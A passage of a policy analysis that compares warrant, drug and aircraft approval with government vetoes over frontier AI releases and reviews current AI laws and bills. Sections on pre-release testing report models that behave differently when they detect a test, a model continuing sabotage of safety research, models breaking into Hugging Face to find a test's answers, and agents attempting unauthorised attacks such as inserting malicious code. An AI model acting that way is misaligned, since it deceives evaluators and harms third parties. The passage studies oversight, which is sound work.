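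**Unlawfulness found later** gives only a minimum count of wrongly approved applications. The MI5 and FBI cases prove that authorisers approved applications they should not have, but few people check for such errors in ordinary criminal cases. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1983 study of 7,500 cases in nine American counties, in which defendants succeeded in excluding physical evidence in only 0.69%. Success may be even rarer now, because the Supreme Court has since let prosecutors use evidence that police gathered in good faith under an invalid warrant. The low rate is weak evidence of how many warrants were sound.

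### Why an authoriser might not look hard

Judges who approve warrants usually hear only from the government. They also meet the same applicants repeatedly, which helps them recognise unreliable officers but gives them a reason to avoid quarrels. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, reported that the foreign intelligence court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. Staff may use those meetings to correct weak drafts, but they could also come to see each case as the government does.

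Workload makes this worse, because a busy authoriser has little time to look for reasons to refuse. Research by de Figueiredo found that federal judges decided faster as a deadline approached and appeared to make more mistakes. A later study also found that deadlines sped judges up, but its results on mistakes were mixed. Warrant judges face similar pressure, often at night. They also seldom learn whether the search found anything, so they can't tell which officers' predictions were reliable.

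All authorisers rely partly on facts the applicant supplies, but they can avoid some of that reliance. The ethics board could have checked the regulator's database in minutes. By contrast, commissioners could learn of MI5's mishandled data only from sources outside its applications. MI5 conceded that it should have told the Commissioner's office, according to 11KBW (2023), a set of barristers' chambers. Authorisers can guard against such omissions only by inspecting the applicant's records or punishing concealment once it is discovered.

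Deference is harder to measure. In a 1979 survey of Virginia judges and magistrates, some reasoned that "the police have the best knowledge of the facts" and so should generally get their warrants. That argument would justify approving almost any application, because the applicant nearly always knows more than the authoriser. UK commissioners have a more demanding role, though they too may defer to intelligence assessments.

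Fear of blame can also push judges towards approval. If a judge refuses to let police tap a suspect's phone and the suspect then bombs a train, newspapers will report the refusal. The target of an unjustified secret warrant will probably never find out about it. Drug regulators face the opposite incentive, because the public notices their wrongful approvals. An authoriser's bias probably depends on which of its mistakes become public. There is little direct evidence of this effect on warrant decisions. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that elections have much influence on Utah's judges, because voters rarely notice warrant decisions.

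Approving may also be less work than refusing. A Utah judge who denies a warrant application has to enter a reason. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted state law to require judges to explain approvals in writing too. That would remove the incentive to approve out of convenience, but judges might copy the officer's explanation. Many of the Utah warrants already seemed to repeat the officer's wording, including the grammatical mistakes.

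### Can approval protect the applicant later?

Prior approval can weaken later accountability if people treat it as proof that an action was proper. The good-faith rule on evidence has this effect to some extent in American courts. Some of the Virginia magistrates also reasoned that they could approve warrants readily because a trial judge would examine the case later. If the trial judge then relies on the warrant, neither the magistrate nor the judge has properly examined the search.

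GAO's investigation included an example of this kind of cover. The federal health department approved its fake company's "assurance", a promise to follow the rules on human research, without checking whether the information was true. The company could then show the boards that the government recognised it. Officials admitted that the process did not meaningfully protect against manipulation, and the director of the responsible office acknowledged that approval could make a company more credible. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) was still calling for someone to examine how effective the boards were.

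The MI5 case is weaker evidence that approval provides cover than it might seem. The tribunal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully, so the commissioners' approval of some of the warrants did not protect the Home Office. The tribunal did leave the warrants in place on national security grounds, and Euronews (2023) reports that Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, called the failings "historic" and said MI5 had kept only a small part of the material too long.

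Approval can also make later review easier, because the applicant has to commit to a written account. The Justice Department's Inspector General could count the errors in the Page applications because the FBI had made specific claims to a court and its own rules required evidence for each one. An agency that acted without applying might have left no comparable record. Approval therefore helps accountability if later reviewers test the application's claims, but it shields the applicant if they check only that approval was given.

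Approval can make later reviewers less suspicious, and this is most dangerous when the original check is weak. Suppose again that an invented AI model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and could cause $50 billion of harm, and that later reviewers have a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous model after 30% of the harm. Suppose also that approval cuts that 60% chance to 50%. If the authoriser catches half of all dangerous models, the veto prevents $290 million of harm on average and the lost vigilance adds $35 million. If the authoriser catches only 2%, the veto prevents about $12 million and the lost vigilance adds about $69 million, so the veto would do more harm than good even if approval were instant and free.

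## How far does the evidence from warrants apply to AI releases?

The history of warrants is a good guide to how an applicant can mislead an authoriser, because AI developers would have much the same opportunities as MI5 and the FBI had. Warrant approval rates are of little use, because they come from judges and boards that decide thousands of similar requests, while governments have examined only a few dozen frontier models. The work of drug and aircraft regulators is closer to judging a model, since they also approve products that many people will use.

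### Warrants and releases compared

| | Surveillance warrant | Frontier model release |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 7,215 UK applications in 2024 | More than 40 US government evaluations in total by May 2026 |
| Question | Do the grounds meet a legal test? | How much harm will the model do? |
| People affected | Usually one target and the people around them | Up to hundreds of millions of users, and others who never use it |
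| Duration | One to six months, then renewal | No end date |
| Evidence | The applicant's account | The applicant's account and the model itself |

The US count comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and includes tests of models already on sale. With so few cases, a good record proves very little. If 2% of models were dangerous, an authoriser who approved 40 without examining any would have a 45% chance of never approving a dangerous one. Outsiders would need some other evidence of scrutiny, such as whether the authoriser catches planted faults, which are easier to arrange for AI than for warrants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already done something similar, according to its summary of a December 2025 paper. It used an auditing game, in which one team hides a fault and another looks for it, to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

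Canada's Intelligence Commissioner is probably the best precedent among the warrant systems, because the Commissioner decides only a few broad authorisations a year and can approve part of one. An AI authoriser could likewise approve a hosted service but refuse publication of the model's weights.

A judge deciding on a warrant asks whether the grounds meet a legal test, which partly means predicting what the search will find. An official authorising an AI release has to predict much more, including who will use the model, what they will try to do with it and whether an existing model would have served them as well. Judges have long experience of applying probable cause and still disagree widely about how much certainty it requires. Officials applying the vague terms of the unpublished American framework could disagree at least as much.

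A wrongly approved warrant usually harms one person and those around them, and a wrong refusal may spoil one investigation. Wrongly approving or refusing a popular model could affect millions of people, so each decision deserves far more effort. There are few enough models that a well-funded agency could examine a dozen a year about as thoroughly as the Justice Department's Inspector General examined the applications about Carter Page. An AI authoriser therefore couldn't easily blame careless decisions on overwork, though a launch date could put it under similar pressure.

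Warrants also expire. When an agency wants to continue, the authoriser can compare the agency's earlier promises with the results, as the Dutch and Canadian bodies do. A government could put an end date on permission to host a model, but an end date on published weights would be meaningless. Even without end dates, leading developers return with a new model every few months, so an authoriser that discovered a company had misled it could demand more evidence next time, as the UK Commissioner did with MI5.

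Warrants and AI releases differ most in the evidence available to reviewers. An AI authoriser can run the model before approving it, whereas a judge cannot observe a search before authorising it. The target of a secret warrant may never learn of it, but outside researchers can start looking for faults in a public model within hours of release. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension came from researchers at Amazon. False approvals are therefore more likely to be discovered for AI than for surveillance, which makes post hoc review more useful as long as the developer can still withdraw the model.

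### What testing before release can establish

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do. If the model then completes a simulated attack, it plainly has the skill. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, the second model to do so.

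The value of a veto depends on how much a model adds to what is already available, which testers can also measure. AISI reported in mid-2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that one of the open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier across a wider set of skills.

Test results sometimes change what developers do even when nobody can order them to change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

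A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence about what it can do than a success, because it might have succeeded with more time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how results change with the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

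AISI also estimated the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled human. The estimate was about two hours when models had 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours when they had 50 million. An authoriser who saw only the test with the lower token limit would have underestimated this length sevenfold. Extra tokens made no difference on a test of health questions. They seem to help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking, and newer models gained more from them than older ones did.

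Outside testers often lack time as well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The American review of up to 30 calendar days would allow about the same amount of time. In three weeks or less, testers can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

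Reviewers also need to see more than the model's answers. Testers with "black-box" access can only ask questions and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Those with "white-box" access can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, which helps them find abilities that questioning misses. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company might also report only results obtained with its safeguards on, so that the model looks less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That may have been true, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's word, much as judges relied on the FBI's word when deciding on warrants.

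Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Testers could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers, and supervising them takes up staff time. A long test can also become outdated, because the developer may change the model substantially before it ends. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

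### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI tried to conceal from an AI agent in a sealed environment where it was, but the agent still worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its staff.

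AISI tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research and found none that started sabotage unprompted. When testers presented an attempt already in progress, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The result for Opus 4.7 is reassuring if the model would act the same way in actual use, but much less so if it recognised the test. Warrant systems have no close equivalent to this problem, because an officer may hide facts from a judge, but the judge's review does not change the facts themselves.

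Tests can also exaggerate danger. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably. An authoriser who treated every test result as a forecast would refuse some safe models.

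To estimate roughly how much reassurance a pass can give, suppose again that 2% of models are dangerous and that the authoriser wrongly refuses 2% of the safe ones.

| Share of dangerous models that testers catch | Chance that an approved model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

A quick test that catches one dangerous model in five barely improves on not testing. More time and better access could greatly reduce the risk, but couldn't eliminate it if some dangerous models behave well in every test. If a quarter of them did, testers who caught all the others would still leave a risk of about 0.5%.

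### What only use reveals

Testers see a tiny sample of what users will do. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million. Testers who held 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service with 50 million conversations a day would produce it about 50 times a day.

Standard tests can miss some faults even when they are common. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Researchers also found that they could get past some safeguards by putting a harmful request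 in the past tense, which nobody had thought to test.

Evaluators also keep learning about a model after its launch. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A longer review might have caught this, but a veto would still need a later review for whatever testers missed.

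Timing matters most for open weights. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills on about July 23, a week after Moonshot opened hosted access and four days before it released the weights. They found that the model trailed the leading American closed models. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned people before the weights came out, but neither had the power to stop a Chinese company from releasing them.

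### The models that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to an internal test of hacking ability they were taking. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the classifiers that screen its public products. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team also noticed the unusual activity.

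One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident. A veto over public release could not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

A government could instead require approval for dangerous internal tests, as *Certified Safe* proposes for large training runs. This probably would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI regarded the test environment as highly isolated, and the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. An authoriser reading the plan would probably have approved it, just as judges approved the FBI's applications when nothing in them looked wrong. Requiring approval might still have helped if it came with conditions, such as live monitoring and an automatic cut-off.

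The Dutch temporary law is a closer parallel than ordinary warrants, because it lets a supervisor stop a hacking operation while it is running. For internal AI tests, that kind of supervision looks more useful than prior approval, if someone is watching closely enough to act within minutes.

Government testers can make the same mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more detail on the unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took against real people during its tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, over about three days. AISI stopped everything within an hour of the first alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the tests live. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task by the permitted route. The most serious attempt, to insert malicious code into a public software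 project, failed because a volunteer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

Pre-deployment testing carries some of the risk it is supposed to measure. Testers learn most about a model's limits when its safeguards are off and it has realistic tools, but the model can also do the most damage under those conditions. A law that required longer tests but not secure places to run them could cause more accidents.

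### Drugs: approval and then years of watching

Drug approval resembles an AI veto more closely than a warrant does, because the company must show that its product is safe, the regulator examines the evidence, and many people then use the product in ways that nobody tested. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32% had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the strongest kind on a drug's label) or a public safety notice.

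Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports 123 such events over a median of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety notices and three withdrawals. Most of the affected drugs stayed on sale because doctors could use them more safely once they knew about the risk, so the count does not mean that the FDA should have refused a third of the drugs it approved. Even a demanding veto leaves many risks to discover after approval, and the usual remedy is to change how people use the product. An AI reviewer who could only suspend a model or do nothing would lack that remedy, which drug regulators use most.

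Rare or slow harms appear only in wider use because most of the main trials behind drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, The Hospitalist reports. More problems turn up later when the FDA accepts less evidence in order to approve a drug sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs approved by this faster route from 2011 to 2020 later needed a safety action. Cancer patients may well prefer to get drugs sooner on less evidence, but that is fair to them only if the FDA keeps monitoring the drugs after approval.

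Deadlines seem to matter too. Downing and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the others, perhaps because they were the easy cases, so the danger may lie in hurrying hard cases to meet a deadline rather than in short reviews themselves. An AI authoriser with a fixed 30-day window would face the same temptation to hurry, particularly if the developer could launch when the time ran out.

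Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has long studied the FDA, explains its behaviour largely through its reputation. *Certified Safe* quotes him calling the agency the "world's most powerful regulatory agency". In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that this power depends on what companies, doctors, politicians and patients believe about the FDA as well as on its legal authority. Part of that reputation came from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence.

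A false approval can badly damage the FDA's reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug later amounts to admitting a mistake. Carpenter's account therefore predicts that the agency will be cautious before approving a drug and somewhat reluctant to withdraw it afterwards. But patients waiting for a treatment are also an audience, and the FDA tends to move faster when they are organised and visible, so its errors depend partly on who is paying attention.

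Warrant judges have no audience comparable to the FDA's. An AI authoriser would have a lopsided one, because developers and their customers would complain about every delay, while the people a dangerous model might harm would not know they were at risk. The authoriser would also need to publish its findings to build a reputation like the FDA's. If it kept its standards and results secret, as the White House has done with its framework, it would have the power to delay releases but little public trust.

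Drugs are a poor comparison for AI models, which are replaced sooner and can change after release. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval* reports a median of 4.2 years from approval to a safety event. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and began releasing its successor eight weeks later, so a reviewer who took four years to find a fault would be investigating a model that few people still used. An approved drug also stays the same substance, whereas a developer can give a model new tools, new instructions or further training overnight, and a change that makes it more useful may also make it more dangerous.

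### Aircraft: when the company checks its own changes

Aircraft regulators routinely deal with changing products, because manufacturers modify a design for decades after its first approval. *Certified Safe* chose American aircraft certification as its model partly because of that system's safety record. It reports that by 2024, US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified.

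Boeing had the MAX approved as a new version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed. The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because they knew the aircraft best and the agency had too few engineers. One change was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing originally described a version with limited power, but during development it let the software move the tail about four times as far and allowed a reading from a single sensor to set it off.

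The US Transportation Department's Inspector General later found that key FAA engineers had not known about the increase. Airline pilots did not know about the software at all, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airlines must give. As with MI5 and the FBI, the approval process failed because the people with the facts did not pass them on.

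Review after approval also failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did, which is a good argument for giving more than one authority the power to act.

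Delegation is tempting for AI for the same reasons. Developers understand their models best, and governments struggle to hire people who do. Some delegation is probably unavoidable. But aircraft engineers can work towards a numerical target of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give quantified assurances of this sort about AI. An AI authoriser who delegated the checking would have no such figure to hold the developer to.

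The most useful lesson from the MAX is that a system can change after regulators assess it. The FAA's engineers assessed one version of MCAS and airlines flew another, and an AI authoriser could easily approve one version of a model while the public uses a different one. Requiring fresh approval for every change would be too slow, and sometimes dangerous. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Fable 5 jailbreak within three weeks, and a second 30-day review would have delayed the fix. An authoriser could let developers tighten safeguards at once and require approval only for changes that make a model more capable. The developer would then decide which kind of change it had made, as Boeing did with MCAS, so outsiders would still need to test the version people are using.

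## How do existing and proposed AI laws combine the two?

In China, a company must clear a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the public. The European Union and three American states let developers release frontier models without permission and rely on officials' powers to act afterwards. Two bills in the US Congress would add a power to suspend a model. The longer one, the FRONTIER bill, would set time limits, a burden of proof and a route to court.

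| Law or bill | When the power acts | Who decides | Test | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Before public launch | Internet regulator | Security assessment, mostly of content | No end date | None in the measures |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale | Usually the provider itself | The Act's rules on risk, data and human oversight | Outside certificates last four or five years | Against an outside assessor's decision |
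| AI Risk Evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Before deployment | Energy Department runs the tests | Taking part, with no pass mark | Programme ends after seven years | No refusal to appeal |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | After release | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious systemic risk | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | At and after release | The developer | Its own published framework | No power to suspend | Courts rule on fines |
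| AI Kill Switch bill (H.R. 9917) | After deployment | Homeland Security Secretary | Loss of control or catastrophic harm | No limit in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) | At any stage | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing, then federal court |

### Rules that act before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services open to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion. The provider assesses its own service and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it before launching, so it works as an ex ante veto.

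The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes only the successes, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or learn how many companies changed their models or gave up.

Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90% of those drawn. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second limit sensibly guards against overcaution. But most of the 31 risks concern content, starting with political content that the government forbids, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The measures also regulate the service and do not require the regulator to approve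 the publication of weights.

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device, to be checked before sale. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does the check itself, signs a declaration and registers the system. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When a provider checks its own system, the company still decides whether to release it, though under threat of legal penalties. Outside control comes mainly after release, from national authorities that can order a system off the market.

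Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill in September 2025. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations unless the developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme and gave officials the material they requested. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would not give officials a veto, because a developer could still release a model that did badly in testing. But officials could delay a release by continuing to request material, because deploying with a request outstanding would be unlawful.

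*Certified Safe* goes much further than any of these by proposing that a regulator approve the training run and then the deployment. No legislature has adopted that scheme for frontier models.

### Rules that act after release

For general-purpose models, the AI Act relies on supervision. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the level of "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

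The Commission cannot use these powers to hold back a model's first release. It can prepare for the release, because companies that signed the EU's code of practice agreed to send it a report on each new model's risks around the time of launch. Recalling an open-weight model would only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

American states have given their officials less power than that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits,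 which begin in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of the three laws lets an official stop a release. The New York legislature passed a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it. Even under that ban, the developer would have judged the risk first.

The AI Kill Switch bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order developers to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its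 models had broken into Hugging Face.

AI companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the central trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

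Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law against Anthropic as reasons for the bill, but the bill might not cover either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the company must offer a covered system to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A covered system must also have cost more than $100 million to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue must come from that particular model, a new one would be exempt for months after launch, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on coverage, so it might close some of these gaps.

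### The FRONTIER bill's verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER bill on the same day as the Kill Switch bill. The FRONTIER bill grew out of their draft Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The newer bill concentrates on catastrophic risk and imposes greater duties on larger developers.

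Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on the model before or at deployment and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending need a licensed verifier.

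The bill's registration requirement is a form of notification rather than a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering, but it only has to list its owners and contacts and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete filing.

Verifiers are the bill's main form of continuing review. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these private organisations, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It must report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time so the company can't negotiate changes before officials see them. The company has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.

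All of this covers internal use of models as well as products. It would also apply to a model that changed after its first assessment. If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must report that within seven days.

A verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A rational authoriser would make a similar calculation, but it is hard for an auditor because nobody can measure the benefits of an unreleased model with much confidence, and a company can always offer an optimistic forecast.

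A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier cannot stop the model, and the Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral.

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits an attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

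The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk that exists now would count even if the harm were years away. On a literal reading, any model that could help make a biological weapon would qualify from its first day. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the Secretary would act long before a court reviewed the decision.

The Secretary can issue a narrow order that restricts certain users, uses or channels of access, or that suspends a model only while a particular safeguard is missing. This would give an AI supervisor an option between suspension and doing nothing, something like the drug regulator's boxed warning. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by renaming a slightly altered copy.

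The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must justify doing so in writing. The longest possible timetable is as follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order reaches the developer and takes effect |
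| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy and the reasons |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued at the last moment lapses, unless renewed |

A developer that requests a hearing on the first day can limit the provisional stage to 37 days, because the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and the order lapses seven days after that decision. At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The standard is low, and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. But the developer does see the case against it, which Anthropic did not when it received the June directive.

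A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. If the Commerce Department has published testing methods that bear on the danger, its staff must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding on current facts each time. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and is entitled to an answer within 14 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring ten years in prison.

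Until an order is final, the only challenges courts may hear are claims that this part of the Act, or the Secretary's position under it, is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a deferential test similar to the one UK judicial commissioners start from.

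This leaves a large gap, because a Secretary who issues a provisional order and lets it lapse after 45 days never has to defend it in court against an ordinary legal challenge. Congress would have a copy, but the Commerce Department would not have to publish it. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts.

### Applying the bill to Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under the FRONTIER bill it would have ended before a court could hear the case. The bill would still have helped Anthropic by requiring the order to describe the dangerous circumstances, state the conditions for lifting it, and reach Congress within three days. Commerce would also have had to explain why the jailbreak could contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack.

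Anthropic's best argument, its evidence that rival models could find the same flaws, might have counted for less under the bill. The bill excludes information that people could get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Evidence that GPT-5.5 or a small Claude model gave the same help would not meet that exclusion. Anthropic could have relied on another clause, which counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a court would have had to reconcile the two. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, because suspending one model achieves little if its rivals offer the same help.

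The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue if an official used any other route. The clause looks like a direct response to the export directive, but it applies only when catastrophe is the stated or substantial ground. An official who cited a smaller security concern could still use export law and avoid the hearing, the deadlines and the burden of proof. The clause would also do little about an informal request like the one OpenAI received, since a company that agrees has nothing to sue over.

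### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill looks likely to pass soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER bill and shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Kill Switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

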